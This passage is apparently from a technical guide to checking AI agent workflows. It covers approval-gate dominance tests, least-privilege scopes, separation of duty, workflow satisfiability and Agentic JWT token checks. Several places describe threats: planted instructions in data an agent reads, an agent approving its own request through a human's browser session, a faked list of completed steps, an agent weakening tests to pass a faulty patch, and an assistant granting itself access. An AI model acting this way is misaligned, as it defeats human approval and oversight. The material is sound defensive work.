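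If the team still needs a quick route for emergencies, it could add a second gate on that route, where an on-call manager approves the plan. Neither gate then dominates step 4, because deleting one leaves the route through the other. The validator should delete both gates and confirm that step 4 is unreachable. It should also check that each route has the right gate, so that an ordinary patch can't go through with only the on-call manager's approval.

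*Guarded Commits* specifies both forms of the check, for a single gate and for branches that need different gates. Its validator made no errors on 999 synthetic plans, including some with a missing gate, the wrong kind of gate, or a gate on only some paths. The researchers generated the plans themselves, so the result supports the algorithm but doesn't show how it would handle real workflow definitions.

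Xavier and colleagues use a version of this check that deletes every human step at once, so it can accept a path whose only human step is writing release notes. A validator should therefore delete only the gates whose approval counts for the step being checked. Their tool also guesses which LangGraph steps involve a person by looking for "human" in the name. It would miss a gate named `security_approval` and could mistake an automated step named `humanize_text` for a human one. Marking gates explicitly in the workflow definition removes the need to guess.

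The path check in their tool is optional. The basic check only tests whether the workflow contains any human step, so the patching workflow would pass even with the emergency arrow. Ten of their 18 test workflows failed the basic check. That figure doesn't show how often real workflows lack a gate, because the researchers wrote the test workflows and deliberately included faults, and some of the ten were low-risk tasks that arguably needed no gate.

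A run can also pass through a gate without approval, because the reviewer may refuse. If both "approved" and "refused" led from step 3 to step 4, step 3 would still dominate step 4. A stricter test keeps the gate and deletes only the "approved" arrow. If the search can still reach step 4, some run can apply a patch that nobody approved.

### Old approvals after a retry

If the team removes the emergency arrow and keeps the retry arrow, step 3 now dominates step 4, but the following run is still a problem.

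| Event | Steps on the record | Current plan approved? |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: analyser reads the manifest | 1 | No plan yet |
| Step 2: planner writes plan A | 1, 2 | No |
| Step 3: reviewer approves plan A | 1, 2, 3 | Yes |
| Step 4: patcher applies plan A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes |
| Step 5: tests fail | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Yes |
| Step 2 again: planner writes plan B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | No |

The graph allows only step 3 next. But a server that follows the nearest-gate rule in Goswami's draft checks only that "step 3 completed" is on the record. A list of step names doesn't show that the planner has written a new plan since the approval, so the server will accept the approval of plan A and let the patcher apply plan B.

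The stronger rule requires each patch to have an approval given after the most recent plan. The server can enforce this by checking that the run's log has an approval between that plan and the patch, or by clearing steps 2 to 5 from the record when the run returns to planning. Binding the approval to the text of plan A would also stop the patcher from using it for plan B.

A definition can itself break the stronger rule even when the gate dominates the privileged step. Suppose the team tries to save time after a failed test by replacing the retry arrow with a new step 7, where the planner revises the plan, and adding the arrows 5→7 and 7→4. Step 3 still dominates step 4, because every run must pass through the gate before its first patch. But on the second attempt, the revised plan goes directly to the patcher.

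To find this fault, the validator deletes the gate, then searches from the start and from every step that writes or changes a plan. A search from step 7 reaches step 4, so the definition fails. With the original retry arrow, a search from step 2 reaches nothing, so the definition passes. If the team has copied the loop for each attempt, the ordinary dominance test is enough, because the validator can check that gate 3b dominates patch 4b. The server must then require step 3b, not 3a, before the second patch.

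### Parallel branches and conditions on data

These searches assume that a run performs one step at a time and can take any arrow. Suppose step 2 starts two branches, one for the approval and one that prepares a test environment, and step 4 waits for both. No run can patch without approval, but after the validator deletes the gate, the search still reaches step 4 through the other branch and raises a false alarm. If step 4 waits for either branch, the alarm is correct. The arrows are identical in both cases, so the validator must also check whether the join waits for both branches or just one.

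The search can also miss faults. Suppose each run includes either the tests or a licence scan, but the next step waits for both. Every run will get stuck at that step. The earlier checks miss this because a path of arrows still leads from each step to the exit.

Similarly, a search that ignores conditions on data can raise false alarms, and Xavier and colleagues have not measured how often this happens. A condition can also block a path that looks open. If the test step records its result as `passed` but the transition to deployment reads `tests_passed`, no run will deploy. car_workflow has a separate function that lists conditions on values that no step declares as output. Its results are only advisory because a step may produce undeclared values at run time.

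*Lean4Agent* (2026) goes further by giving each step preconditions and postconditions. In the patching workflow, an approved plan could be a postcondition of step 3 and a precondition of step 4. The checker then verifies that earlier steps supply everything later steps need. It assumes that a model can do its step correctly when the preconditions hold, but an agent may fail to. A pass shows that the definition is consistent under that assumption, so other controls still have to catch an agent that does the wrong thing.

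### Workflow nets and soundness

A workflow net is a more detailed model that represents parallel work exactly. The computer scientist Wil van der Aalst developed methods for checking these nets in the study of business processes. Each node in the net is either a *transition*, which represents a piece of work, or a *place*, which can hold markers that show how far a run has got. Researchers call these markers tokens, but they are unrelated to access tokens.

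A transition can happen only when each place leading into it holds a marker. It removes one marker from each of those places and adds one to each place it leads to. A step that waits for two branches is therefore a transition with two incoming places. A choice is a single place that leads to two transitions, only one of which can take its one marker. A run starts with one marker in the start place and should finish with one in the end place.

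A workflow net is *sound* if it meets three conditions:

- From every state that a run can reach, the run can still finish.
- When a marker reaches the end place, no other markers remain.
- Every transition can happen in at least one run.

The run that chooses one branch and then waits for both breaks the first condition. The opposite mistake is to start the tests and the licence scan together but deploy as soon as either finishes. This breaks the second condition, because a marker remains in the testing branch if deployment ends the run while the tests are still going.

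These faults occur in practice. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (Blondin, Finkel and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found faults such as deadlocks in over 20% of a collection of business process models by the software company SAP. This is better evidence than the 18 test workflows, because nobody built the collection to test a validator. But the models describe ordinary business processes, so the rate for agent workflows could be quite different.

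Checking soundness can take much longer than searching a graph, because the program has to consider combinations of markers. Twenty parallel steps, each either finished or not, have just over a million combinations. Soundness is even harder to check when retries restore used-up limits, and Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that no general procedure can decide it for nets with such resets. If the definition limits every counter and the number of markers in each place, the number of states is finite and a program can examine them all, though this may be slow.

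Soundness also doesn't cover approvals. The patching workflow with the emergency arrow is sound, because every run can finish and every step is useful in some run. A team that checks soundness still needs the dominance test.

### Model checking rules about order

A model checker explores every state that a system can reach and tests whether any of them breaks a stated rule. The rules often use temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. The rule for a fresh approval could be:

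`G (plan → (¬patch W approve))`

`G` means "always", `¬` means "not", and `W` means that the condition before it holds until the event after it happens, or forever if that event never happens. The whole rule means that after every plan, no patch happens until there is an approval. To cover a run that patches without any plan, the team would add the rule `¬patch W approve`, which applies from the start of the run.

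The checker can turn both rules into one small state machine. It starts in the state "no current approval", and an approval moves it to "approved". A new plan moves it back to "no current approval", and a patch without a current approval moves it to "violated". The checker then searches all reachable pairs of a workflow step and a rule state. With six steps and three rule states, there are at most 18 pairs. The search finds the emergency path 1→2→4 and, in the version with step 7, the path 1→2→3→4→5→7→4.

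The method also handles parallel branches if the checker searches the states of a workflow net instead of single steps, although the number of combinations grows in the same way. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025) translates sound workflow nets into temporal rules for finite runs, so a team could express a workflow and its security rules in the same logic.

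People who use a general-purpose model checker have to describe the workflow in the checker's own language. Xavier and colleagues needed about 60 lines to describe an eight-step email workflow for the SPIN model checker. If someone changes the workflow and forgets to update the description, the checker examines the old workflow. Their tool avoids this by reading the graph from the agent framework. Its structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on a synthetic graph of 5,000 steps, so computing time is not a problem for workflows like those in their test set, which had 5 to 12 steps.

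A rule that doesn't match what its author meant is a bigger risk. Their example of a deployment rule, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, requires approval *after* deployment, because `F` means "eventually". By their definition, the tool reports a violation only if a second deployment happens before an approval, so a run that deploys once and never gets approval passes. Their rule language also has no direct way to write "no deployment until approval", although the optional path check covers that case. A team should test every rule on a definition it knows is wrong, such as the one with the emergency arrow.

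A language model can also review the definition. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that a model reviewing agents' plans found at most 90% of the faults. The survey also warns that a model that writes unsafe plans can justify them when it reviews its own work. A model may find a problem that nobody wrote a rule for, such as deleting a backup too early, but it shouldn't replace a graph search, which takes milliseconds and finds every path around a gate.

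### What existing validators check

Most validators were designed to catch workflows that break down, not workflows that skip an approval. Commenda's *validation rules* require exactly one start step and one end step before a workflow can go live. *Module workflow_validation*, the documentation for a Rust validator, lists checks for cycles, unreachable steps, missing dependencies and excessive size. A workflow could pass either set of checks and still contain a path that avoids an approval.

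| Check | car_workflow | *Module workflow_validation* | Xavier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable steps | Warning | Error | Exits only |
| Steps that cannot finish | No | Not listed | Yes |
| Cycles | Warning | Error | Only those with no way out |
| Paths around a gate | No | Not listed | Optional |

If the team removed the retry arrow but kept the emergency arrow, car_workflow would find no structural fault in the patching workflow. Any validator that already searches for unreachable steps can add the dominance test with little extra work, by leaving out the gate and running the same search again.

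A path around a gate should be an error that blocks the release. Xavier and colleagues' tool lets users exclude steps from its checks, which is useful for false alarms. But excluding step 4 from the gate check has the same effect as deleting its gate, so a team should require the same review for both changes.

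## Checking the permissions and approvers of each step

The dominance test covers only steps that someone has marked as needing a gate, and it accepts a gate where requesters can approve their own requests. The validator therefore also has to check each step's scopes and who may approve at each gate.

### The smallest set of scopes for each step

Workflow systems often attach permissions to steps instead of people. As Fong explains in *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018), a person gets a step's permissions only when the system assigns that person to the step. This works for agents too. The patcher gets `repo:write` for step 4 and should be unable to use it during any other step.

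To find the smallest set of scopes for a step, the author lists the operations the step performs and looks up the scope the resource server requires for each. If several scopes would do, the author picks the narrowest. The validator then compares this set with the scopes in the definition. A scope that no operation needs is excess, and a missing scope will make the step fail partway through.

| Step | Operations | Smallest set | Scopes in the definition | Difference |
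|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Analyse | Read the manifest | `repo:read` | `repo:read` | None |
| 2. Plan | Read the analyser's findings | None | `repo:read` | Remove `repo:read` |
| 4. Patch | Change the manifest | `repo:write` | `repo:write` | None |
| 5. Test | Fetch the patched code and run the tests | `repo:read`, `test:run` | `repo:read`, `test:run` | None |
| 6. Deploy | Release the tested package | `deploy:production` | `deploy:production` | None |

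The table assumes that `repo:write` includes permission to read. It shows one excess scope, at step 2. If the planner has to read source code to see how the software uses the package, the author should add that operation to the list and keep the scope.

Logs from test runs can help with the list of operations, but they can leave out operations that a step needs only after a rare failure and include ones the agent didn't need to perform. If the analyser opened a file of passwords during a test run, that doesn't mean it needs access to passwords.

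Even the smallest set of permissions may allow too much, because one scope usually covers many operations. With `repo:write`, the patcher can change the login code as well as the manifest. To prevent this, an enforcement point has to check the arguments of each call, such as the file path. Developers often have to add this check themselves. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks, all of which control which tools an agent can use but don't check argument values by default.

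### Scopes that are dangerous together

A team might save effort by having one agent perform every automated step. Each of the agent's permission scopes would still match a step that needs it, but the agent could combine scopes meant for different steps.

| Scopes held by one agent | What the agent could do |
|---|---|
| `repo:write` and `test:run` | Weaken the tests, then run them to get a pass for a faulty patch |
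| `repo:write` and `deploy:production` | Put code that nobody has reviewed into the running service |
| `repo:read` and permission to post on outside websites | Publish private source code |

Issuing a separate token for each step keeps the agent from holding two scopes at once, but the agent can still weaken a test during step 4 and benefit from the change during step 5.

To find such combinations, the validator collects the scopes of all the steps an agent may perform and checks them against a list of forbidden combinations. It should include the agent's steps in other workflows, because the patcher might also have `deploy:production` in a separate release workflow. If several agents share a credential, the validator should treat them as one agent.

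Splitting the work between agents helps only if one agent can't get another to misuse its scopes. The analyser did this when it asked the patcher to change a login file. Scopes also have to narrow when one agent delegates work to another.

### Deciding which operations are privileged

Whether an operation needs an approval gate depends mainly on whether the team can undo it, how many people and systems it affects, and how sensitive the data is.

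Undoing an operation means reversing all its effects, not just restoring a file. Shah and Kathrotia point out that on live websites nobody can roll back a submitted form or a sent message. A deployment is partly reversible, because the team can restore the old version of the software but perhaps not the customer records the new version deleted.

| Operation | Can the team undo it? | Reach | Data | Privileged? |
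|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the manifest | Nothing to undo | One project | Not sensitive | No |
| Run tests in an isolated environment | Yes | The test environment | Test data | No |
| Write to the main branch | Yes, but other work may already depend on it | Every later build | Source code | Yes |
| Deploy to the running service | Partly | All users | Customer records | Yes |
| Read the key that signs releases | No, because the reader may have copied it | Everyone who trusts the signature | Secret | Yes |

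An operation should be classified as privileged if any one answer indicates a serious risk. A system that averaged the answers might classify a write to the main branch as unprivileged, because the team can usually undo it.

Limits on an operation can change its classification. If the patcher could write only to a separate branch, its mistakes would be easy to undo and would affect nobody else. The team could then reasonably put the gate before the merge into the main branch. Looking for such limits before adding a gate can spare reviewers from dozens of trivial requests, which would probably lead them to stop reading carefully.

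The team lists the type of gate each privileged scope requires. For each step with a privileged scope, the validator runs the dominance test on the gates of that type and rejects the definition if any path reaches the step without passing through one. This catches a step whose author set the approval field to false by mistake, because the validator uses the scope and ignores that field. A scope that isn't on the list should count as privileged until someone classifies it.

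Suppose the list requires a plan approval before `repo:write` and a deployment approval before `deploy:production`. Step 4 passes, but step 6 fails because the only approval gate before it is for the plan. The team therefore adds a deployment approval gate between steps 5 and 6.

### Comparing two policies with a solver

Permissions can also widen after the first check, when someone edits the definition or an agent asks for more access during a run. If the permissions are a plain list of scope names, software can detect this just by looking for names that weren't on the old list. The comparison is harder if the permissions also include conditions on arguments.

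Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that compares such policies automatically. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool, depending on the arguments. Rules that forbid a call take precedence, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. Suppose the patcher has this rule:

`allow write_file when path == "package.json"`

An agent's policy might allow it to write to some paths ending in `.json`, but not to `config.json`. If someone proposes a new policy that allows any path ending in `.json`, Progent gives both policies to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. Writing to `config.json` is such a call, so the change is an expansion and needs approval. The reverse change allows no new calls,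 so it is a narrowing and Progent applies it automatically.

In the paper's notation, *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* is a narrowing if *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*), and otherwise it is an expansion. A change that removes one permission and adds a different one is therefore an expansion. Comparing only the text of the policies would be unreliable, because deleting a forbid rule widens the policy, and adding an allow rule changes nothing if a forbid rule already covers the same calls.

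In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information. A planted instruction might cause the model to propose a wider policy, but the solver will classify the change as an expansion and send it for approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. With GPT-4o as the model, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the approver accepted every expansion. The first policy alone cut the share to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Most of the protection in these tests therefore came from a narrow first policy. The review also took little work, since only 6% of the changes were expansions. But a busy approver would probably miss some bad rules that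 a reviewer in an experiment would catch. Newer models may also resist more of these attacks unaided, which would make the gain smaller.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write. It also warns that planted text could cause an update to relax the rules. The solver check prevents this as long as the approver refuses such updates. It doesn't ensure that the original policy is correct and complete, because it shows only whether the new policy is wider than the old one. If the analyser starts with `repo:write`, every later change can count as a narrowing and still leave the analyser able to change the code. The team therefore needs to work out the smallest set of scopes before relying on comparisons.

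Release software can use the same comparison to identify which edits to a workflow definition need the strictest review. The comparison covers only permissions, so the software still has to run the dominance test to detect a deleted gate.

### Separation of duty and binding of duty

*Separation of duty* requires different people to perform two given steps. In the purchasing example in *Constraint Expressions and Workflow Satisfiability* (Crampton and Gutin, 2018), the person who signs for a delivery may not also countersign. *Binding of duty* requires the same person to perform both steps. For example, the person who requested a patch might have to confirm that it solved the problem.

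Some sets of rules contradict themselves no matter who is available. If the same person must perform steps A and B, and the same person must perform B and C, then one person must perform all three. Adding a rule that different people must perform A and C makes the workflow impossible to complete. Crampton and Gutin's method finds these contradictions by merging steps that binding rules assign to the same person. Only someone permitted to perform every step in a merged group may perform the group.

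*The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (Bergé, Crampton and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes between static and dynamic separation rules. A static rule prevents anyone from having permission for both of the steps it separates, while a dynamic rule allows a person to have both permissions but not to use them in the same run. Static rules are easier to check, but they leave fewer possible approvers for each step, so a small team will usually need dynamic ones.

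Agents complicate these rules because they act for people. Suppose Ana, an engineer, tells her agent to request a patch. If the system records the agent as the requester, Ana can approve her own request, and the log will show different names for the requester and approver. The system should therefore record Ana as the requester.

A more serious problem arises if an agent can use a person's session, the logged-in connection between a browser and a service. Suppose Ben is an approver and an agent controls his browser. The agent could open the approval page and accept its own request. The log would record Ben as the approver, so no rule that checks names could detect the fault. The approval service has to refuse any session that an agent can use, and approvers need a separate login that agents can't reach.

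*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that separation turns into self-approval if agents can approve each other's requests. The paper also cites Microsoft guidance in which one agent prepares financial transactions and another validates them. A second agent can catch mistakes, but a planted comment that fools the first may fool the second too. The second agent's verdict can be evidence for the approver, but it shouldn't count as the approval. The validator should reject any approvers' group that contains an agent's account.

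### The workflow satisfiability problem

Even if every rule is sensible on its own, there may be no way to follow them all. The *workflow satisfiability problem* asks whether there is at least one way to assign people to the steps. In Crampton and Gutin's definition, a workflow has:

- a set of steps *S*
- a set of people *U*
- authorizations *A*, a set of pairs (*s*, *u*) meaning that person *u* may perform step *s*
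- a set of constraints *C*, such as separation of duty

An assignment *π* gives each step *s* a person *π*(*s*). It is valid if (*s*, *π*(*s*)) is in *A* for every step and *π* satisfies every constraint in *C*. The workflow is satisfiable if a valid assignment exists. *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers* (2021) distinguishes authorizations, which involve one step, from constraints, which involve at least two.

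In the patching workflow, people make the request, approve the plan and approve the deployment. Agents do the rest, so the check can leave their steps out. Suppose the team has three people with these authorizations:

| Person | Request the patch | Approve the plan | Approve the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cy | No | No | Yes |

The requester must differ from the plan's approver, who must differ from the deployment's approver:

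*π*(request) ≠ *π*(plan approval)

*π*(plan approval) ≠ *π*(deployment approval)

Only Ana can make the request, so she can't approve the plan. Ben has to approve it, which means he can't approve the deployment, so Cy has to. Three people can be assigned to three steps in 27 ways. Four of these respect the authorizations, and only one of those four also satisfies both constraints.

| Request | Plan approval | Deployment approval | Result |
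|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | Ben | Ana approves her own request |
| Ana | Ana | Cy | Ana approves her own request |
| Ana | Ben | Ben | Ben gives both approvals |
| Ana | Ben | Cy | Valid |

A validator that only counted the approvers at each gate would find two for the plan and two for the deployment, but would miss how close the workflow is to being impossible to complete.

The two constraints also don't prevent the requester from approving the deployment. Nobody is currently authorized to do both, but an administrator can change the authorizations at any time. To rule this out, the team should add the constraint *π*(request) ≠ *π*(deployment approval).

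### How hard the check is

The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. One of these is graph colouring, which means colouring the nodes of a graph with a fixed number of colours so that connected nodes differ. Any colouring problem can be turned into a workflow by making each node a step, each colour a person who may perform every step, and each connection a separation rule, so that a valid assignment of people to steps gives a valid colouring.

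The simplest method tries every assignment of people to steps. With *n* people and *k* steps, there are *n*^*k* assignments. A computer can check all 125,000 assignments for 50 people and three steps almost instantly, but with ten steps there are about 98 quadrillion.

Most practical constraints depend only on whether the same person performs certain steps, not on who that person is. Researchers call these constraints *user-independent*. They include separation of duty, binding of duty and all the constraints in the ANSI standard for role-based access control, according to *Pattern Backtracking Algorithm for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2014).

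A program can then group the steps before it assigns people to them. Three steps have only five possible groupings, from one person doing everything to a different person for each step, and the two constraints in the example rule out three of them. In one of the remaining groupings, the requester also approves the deployment, but nobody has permission to do both. The other has three different people, which leads to Ana, Ben and Cy.

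Ten steps can be grouped in 115,975 ways, however many people there are. Cohen, Crampton and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithms for the workflow satisfiability problem engineered for counting constraints*, use this fact in an algorithm that considers one person at a time. If two partial assignments cover the same steps and group them in the same way, the algorithm keeps only one. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of steps but only polynomially with the number of people, which makes the problem *fixed-parameter tractable*. With arbitrary constraints, such as complicated rules about named individuals, the problem isn't fixed-parameter tractable unless a widely accepted hypothesis in complexity theory is false.

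Cohen and colleagues' algorithm did better than SAT4J, a general-purpose solver, on workflows with many constraints. SAT4J couldn't solve some of these, usually because it ran out of memory, but it was usually faster when there were few constraints. *Iterative Plan Construction for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2013) reports similar tests on workflows of 16 to 24 steps, with ten times as many people as steps. Both papers used synthetic workflows, and the 2013 paper notes that real ones are hard to obtain. That matters little for the patching workflow, because it has only three human steps and a program can try every assignment.

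### Absences and workarounds

In the example, the workflow is blocked if any one person is absent. Without Ana, nobody can make the request. Without Ben, only Ana could approve the plan, and she requested it. Without Cy, Ben would have to give both approvals.

A workflow is *resilient* if people can still complete it when some of them are away. In the simplest form, static resiliency, the absences happen before the run starts. Fong defines a workflow as statically resilient for a number *t* if a valid assignment remains when any *t* or fewer people are absent. The example is satisfiable but not resilient even for *t* = 1.

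Suppose Cy is on leave and attackers are already exploiting the flaw. *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) describes the choice an administrator then faces between granting extra permissions, which breaks the intended policy, and canceling the run, which stops the work.

Under pressure, the administrator will probably grant the permission. If Ana becomes a deployment approver, she can request the patch, Ben can approve the plan, and Ana can approve the deployment. The system reports no violation because both original constraints are satisfied, even though Ana has approved the deployment of her own request. She may also keep the permission after Cy returns. Ben could instead borrow Cy's password, but the log would then attribute Ben's actions to Cy. An agent may also look for a way around the rule, like the assistant that tried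 to grant access itself after hearing that the dashboard's owner was out.

The team can avoid this by adding one person, Dee, who may only make requests. The workflow then survives any one absence, even with the third constraint in place:

| Absent | Request | Plan approval | Deployment approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Dee | Ben | Cy |
| Ben | Dee | Ana | Cy |
| Cy | Dee | Ana | Ben |
| Dee | Ana | Ben | Cy |

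Nobody needs new approval permissions. Ana could already approve plans, but as the only requester she could never use that permission. If each person is available 90% of the time and absences are independent, the team of three can complete a run about 73% of the time. Adding Dee raises this to about 95%. Real absences often coincide, for example during holidays, so 95% is probably too high.

Fong also describes two stricter forms of resiliency for longer runs. In *decremental* resiliency, people may leave during the run and don't return. The team of four can handle one departure if it assigns the steps carefully. With everyone present, Dee should make the request and Ana should approve the plan, which leaves both Ben and Cy able to approve the deployment. If Ana made the request instead, losing either Ben or Cy would block the run.

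In *dynamic* resiliency, people can return while others leave. The team of four is not resilient in this sense. If Dee is away on Monday, Ana has to make the request. If Dee returns on Tuesday but Ben is away, nobody can approve the plan. In practice the run could wait for Ben, but the plan's approval gate closes after three days.

In general, static resiliency is much harder to check than satisfiability, and the two stricter forms are thought to be harder still. For a small team, a program can check static resiliency by removing each possible group of absent people and testing whether the remaining people can complete the workflow. With 20 people and two absences, that means 190 satisfiability checks. The team should repeat them whenever someone joins, leaves or changes role, because these changes can make the workflow impossible to complete even if its definition stays the same.

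A check during the run can prevent some deadlocks. Suppose Dee has made the request and Cy then falls ill. Ben is allowed to approve the plan, but if he does, nobody can approve the deployment. Before accepting his approval, the system can use a method that Crampton and Gutin describe. It fixes the people who performed the completed steps, adds Ben as the plan's approver and tests whether a valid assignment exists for the remaining steps. If the system excludes people who are away, the test fails here, so the system should send the plan to Ana instead.

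Workflows with branches need a separate check for each route. *Bounded and Approximate Strong Satisfiability in Workflows* (Crampton, Gutin and Majumdar, 2019) calls a workflow *strongly satisfiable* if it has a valid assignment for every set of steps that a run might contain. For example, the ordinary route through the patching workflow might work while the emergency route is impossible, because the only on-call manager is also the only person who can request a patch.

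They also discuss giving each broken rule a penalty, so that software can find the least harmful assignment when no valid one exists. A team could use this to decide in advance which rule to relax in an emergency and who must approve the exception. This is safer than leaving the decision to an administrator during an attack, but the penalties are the team's estimates of risk. The rule against approving one's own request should never be relaxed.

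## Enforcing prerequisite steps before a token is issued

A workflow definition that passes every check restricts an agent only if some component enforces it during the run. The authorization server can do this early by refusing to give the patcher a token with `repo:write` until steps 1 to 3 are complete. Until then, the patcher can't write to the repository unless it has another credential.

Goswami's Agentic JWT draft describes this check in enough detail to try it on the patching workflow. The check stops an agent that skips a step by mistake. But the server gets the list of completed steps from the application that runs the agents, so it can't stop an application that sends a false list.

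### The token request

In Goswami's design, the application includes a *shim*, a library that handles the protocol for its agents. The shim tracks the workflow and requests a token, called an intent token, when an agent needs to call a service. For step 4, the request could look like this, with the checksum shortened:

```json
{
  "grant_type": "agent_checksum",
  "agent_id": "vulnerability-patcher-v1",
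  "computed_checksum": "sha256:a3c7f2e8...",
  "workflow_enabled": true,
  "workflow_id": "auto-patch-workflow-v1",
  "workflow_step": "step_4_apply_patch",
  "requested_scopes": ["repo:write"],
  "audience": "https://api.github.com",
  "delegation_context": {
    "chain": ["supervisor-agent", "patch-planner", "vulnerability-patcher-v1"],
    "completed_steps": [
      "step_1_analyze_manifest",
      "step_2_create_patch_plan",
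      "step_3_approval_gate"
    ]
  }
}
```

`audience` names the service that will receive the token. `computed_checksum` is a SHA-256 hash of the agent's prompt, tool descriptions and model settings. `chain` lists the agents that the work passed through before reaching the patcher, and `completed_steps` lists the steps that the shim has recorded as finished.

The application must also present its own credential, such as an ordinary OAuth token, which keeps outsiders from requesting tokens in the patcher's name. The credential doesn't make the list of steps more reliable, because the same application writes the list.

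### The server's five checks

The server must do the following in order, and it returns an error at the first failure:

1. Confirm that the grant type, which identifies the kind of request, is `agent_checksum`.
2. Confirm that the agent is in the registry.
3. Compare the submitted checksum with the agent's latest registered one.
4. If `workflow_enabled` is true, confirm that the agent may perform the step, that the required earlier steps are complete and that the run has any approval it needs.
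5. Create and sign the token.

Check 3 catches changes that someone forgot to register, such as a new tool for the patcher. It can't catch planted instructions, because the checksum covers the agent's prompt template, not the files the agent reads. By default the checksum also leaves out each tool's code, so a rewritten tool with the same description passes. A compromised application can also pass the check, because it computes the checksum itself and can copy the registered value from an earlier token.

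None of the five checks compares `requested_scopes` with the step. The draft lets the server grant fewer scopes than the agent requested and lists binding scopes to steps as a countermeasure, but it gives no rule for deciding which scopes a step may use. An implementation should therefore refuse any request that exceeds the minimum set of scopes for the step.

### An accepted and a refused request for step 4

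For check 4, the server gets the names of the required earlier steps and the nearest earlier gate from its registry, then looks for them in `completed_steps`. The request above lists all three earlier steps, so the server issues a token.

Now suppose the reviewer hasn't answered by Friday evening and the shim lists only steps 1 and 2. The gate is missing both as a required step and as an approval. The server refuses with the HTTP status 403, which means "forbidden", and an error such as this:

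```json
{
  "error": "workflow_step_unauthorized",
  "error_description": "Nobody has approved the patch plan yet.",
  "missing_steps": ["step_3_approval_gate"]
}
```

An application that made an honest mistake can use this response to put the run on hold until the reviewer answers, instead of letting the agent look for another way to apply the patch. But a dishonest application can add the names listed in `missing_steps` and try again.

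The detailed procedure omits the part of check 4 that verifies whether this agent may perform this step. The draft's registered workflow assigns step 1 to `vulnerability-analyzer`, but in a later example the supervisor agent requests and receives the token for that step. A developer who implemented only the detailed procedure would also let the planner request the patcher's token. The server should refuse to issue a token if the requesting agent doesn't match the step's `agent_id` or if the step has no `agent_id`.

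### What the token contains

| Part of the token | Contents |
|---|---|
| Standard claims | The issuer, the intended service, the agent, the scopes, a unique token number, and the times of issue and expiry |
| `cnf` | The agent's public key |
| `intent` | The workflow, the step, the agent performing it, a hash of the delegation chain and a hash of the completed steps |
| `agent_proof` | The agent's checksum and registration number |

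A *claim* is a named piece of information in the token. The server signs all the claims, so nobody can alter one without invalidating the signature. The public key lets a service require proof that the caller holds the matching private key, which makes a stolen token much less useful. The draft recommends a token lifetime of about five minutes.

The step claim is the main improvement over an ordinary OAuth token, because it lets a service refuse a write from an agent whose token is for step 2. However, neither the request nor the token identifies the run, so if the team is patching two packages under the same definition, the server can't determine which package the approval on the list is for.

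*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025), the research paper that accompanies the draft, gives the token an `execution_context` claim with the repository, branch and commit. That would tell most runs apart, but the draft's list of claims doesn't include it.

### A false list of completed steps

The server issues a token in two cases where it should refuse:

| Has the reviewer approved? | Request for step 4 | Server's response |
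|---|---|---|
| Yes | Lists steps 1 to 3 | Token |
| No | Lists steps 1 and 2 | Error |
| No | Lists steps 1 to 3 | Token |
| No | Leaves out `workflow_enabled` | Token |

In the third case, the application has added `step_3_approval_gate` to the list, and the server has nothing to compare it with. This could be deliberate, if an attacker controls the application, or the result of a programming error, for example if the shim records a step as finished when it starts. If the application lets the model fill in the list, a planted comment about an approval could end up in it.

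The design depends heavily on the shim. Goswami's paper describes it as tamper-proof and says it sends a hash of its own code with each request, but a modified shim could send the hash of the original. The paper also offers an optional stronger check, in which a protected part of the processor attests to the code that is running. The draft's token request has no field for either kind of proof. Even an unmodified shim can record only the calls that pass through it, such as the verifier's call to the test tool, and not a reviewer's decision on an approval page.

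The draft lists manipulating workflow state tracking as a way to skip steps. Its countermeasure A8 has the authorization server maintain the state of each run. This would solve the problem, but the draft doesn't define a message for reporting that a step has finished, and its detailed procedure reads only the application's list.

A server could try to infer the state from the tokens it has issued. A token for step 2 shows that the planner was about to start, not that it finished. Step 3 leaves no trace because no agent requests a token for it. A diagram in the draft shows the server asking the user for approval when the patcher requests a token, which would give the server direct evidence. In the accompanying text, however, the user has already approved and the server only checks that step 3 is on the list.

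### The hash of completed steps

The token's `step_sequence_hash` is meant to let the resource server detect skipped steps too. To compute it for step 4, the authorization server joins the step names with vertical bars and keeps the first 16 hexadecimal characters of the result:

`SHA256("step_1_analyze_manifest|step_2_create_patch_plan|step_3_approval_gate|step_4_apply_patch")`

A resource server that has the workflow definition can compute the expected hash and compare it with the one it receives. This would catch an authorization server that issued a token despite an incomplete list of steps. But the hash depends only on the step names, so a match doesn't show that anyone performed the steps. An application that adds step 3 to the list without an approval gets the same hash as one whose reviewer approved the plan.

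Sixteen hexadecimal characters hold 64 bits, a quarter of the full hash. An attacker would need around 2^64 (18 quintillion) attempts to find a different list with the same shortened hash. Using the full hash would be better practice, but it wouldn't help here, because an attacker can just send the right names.

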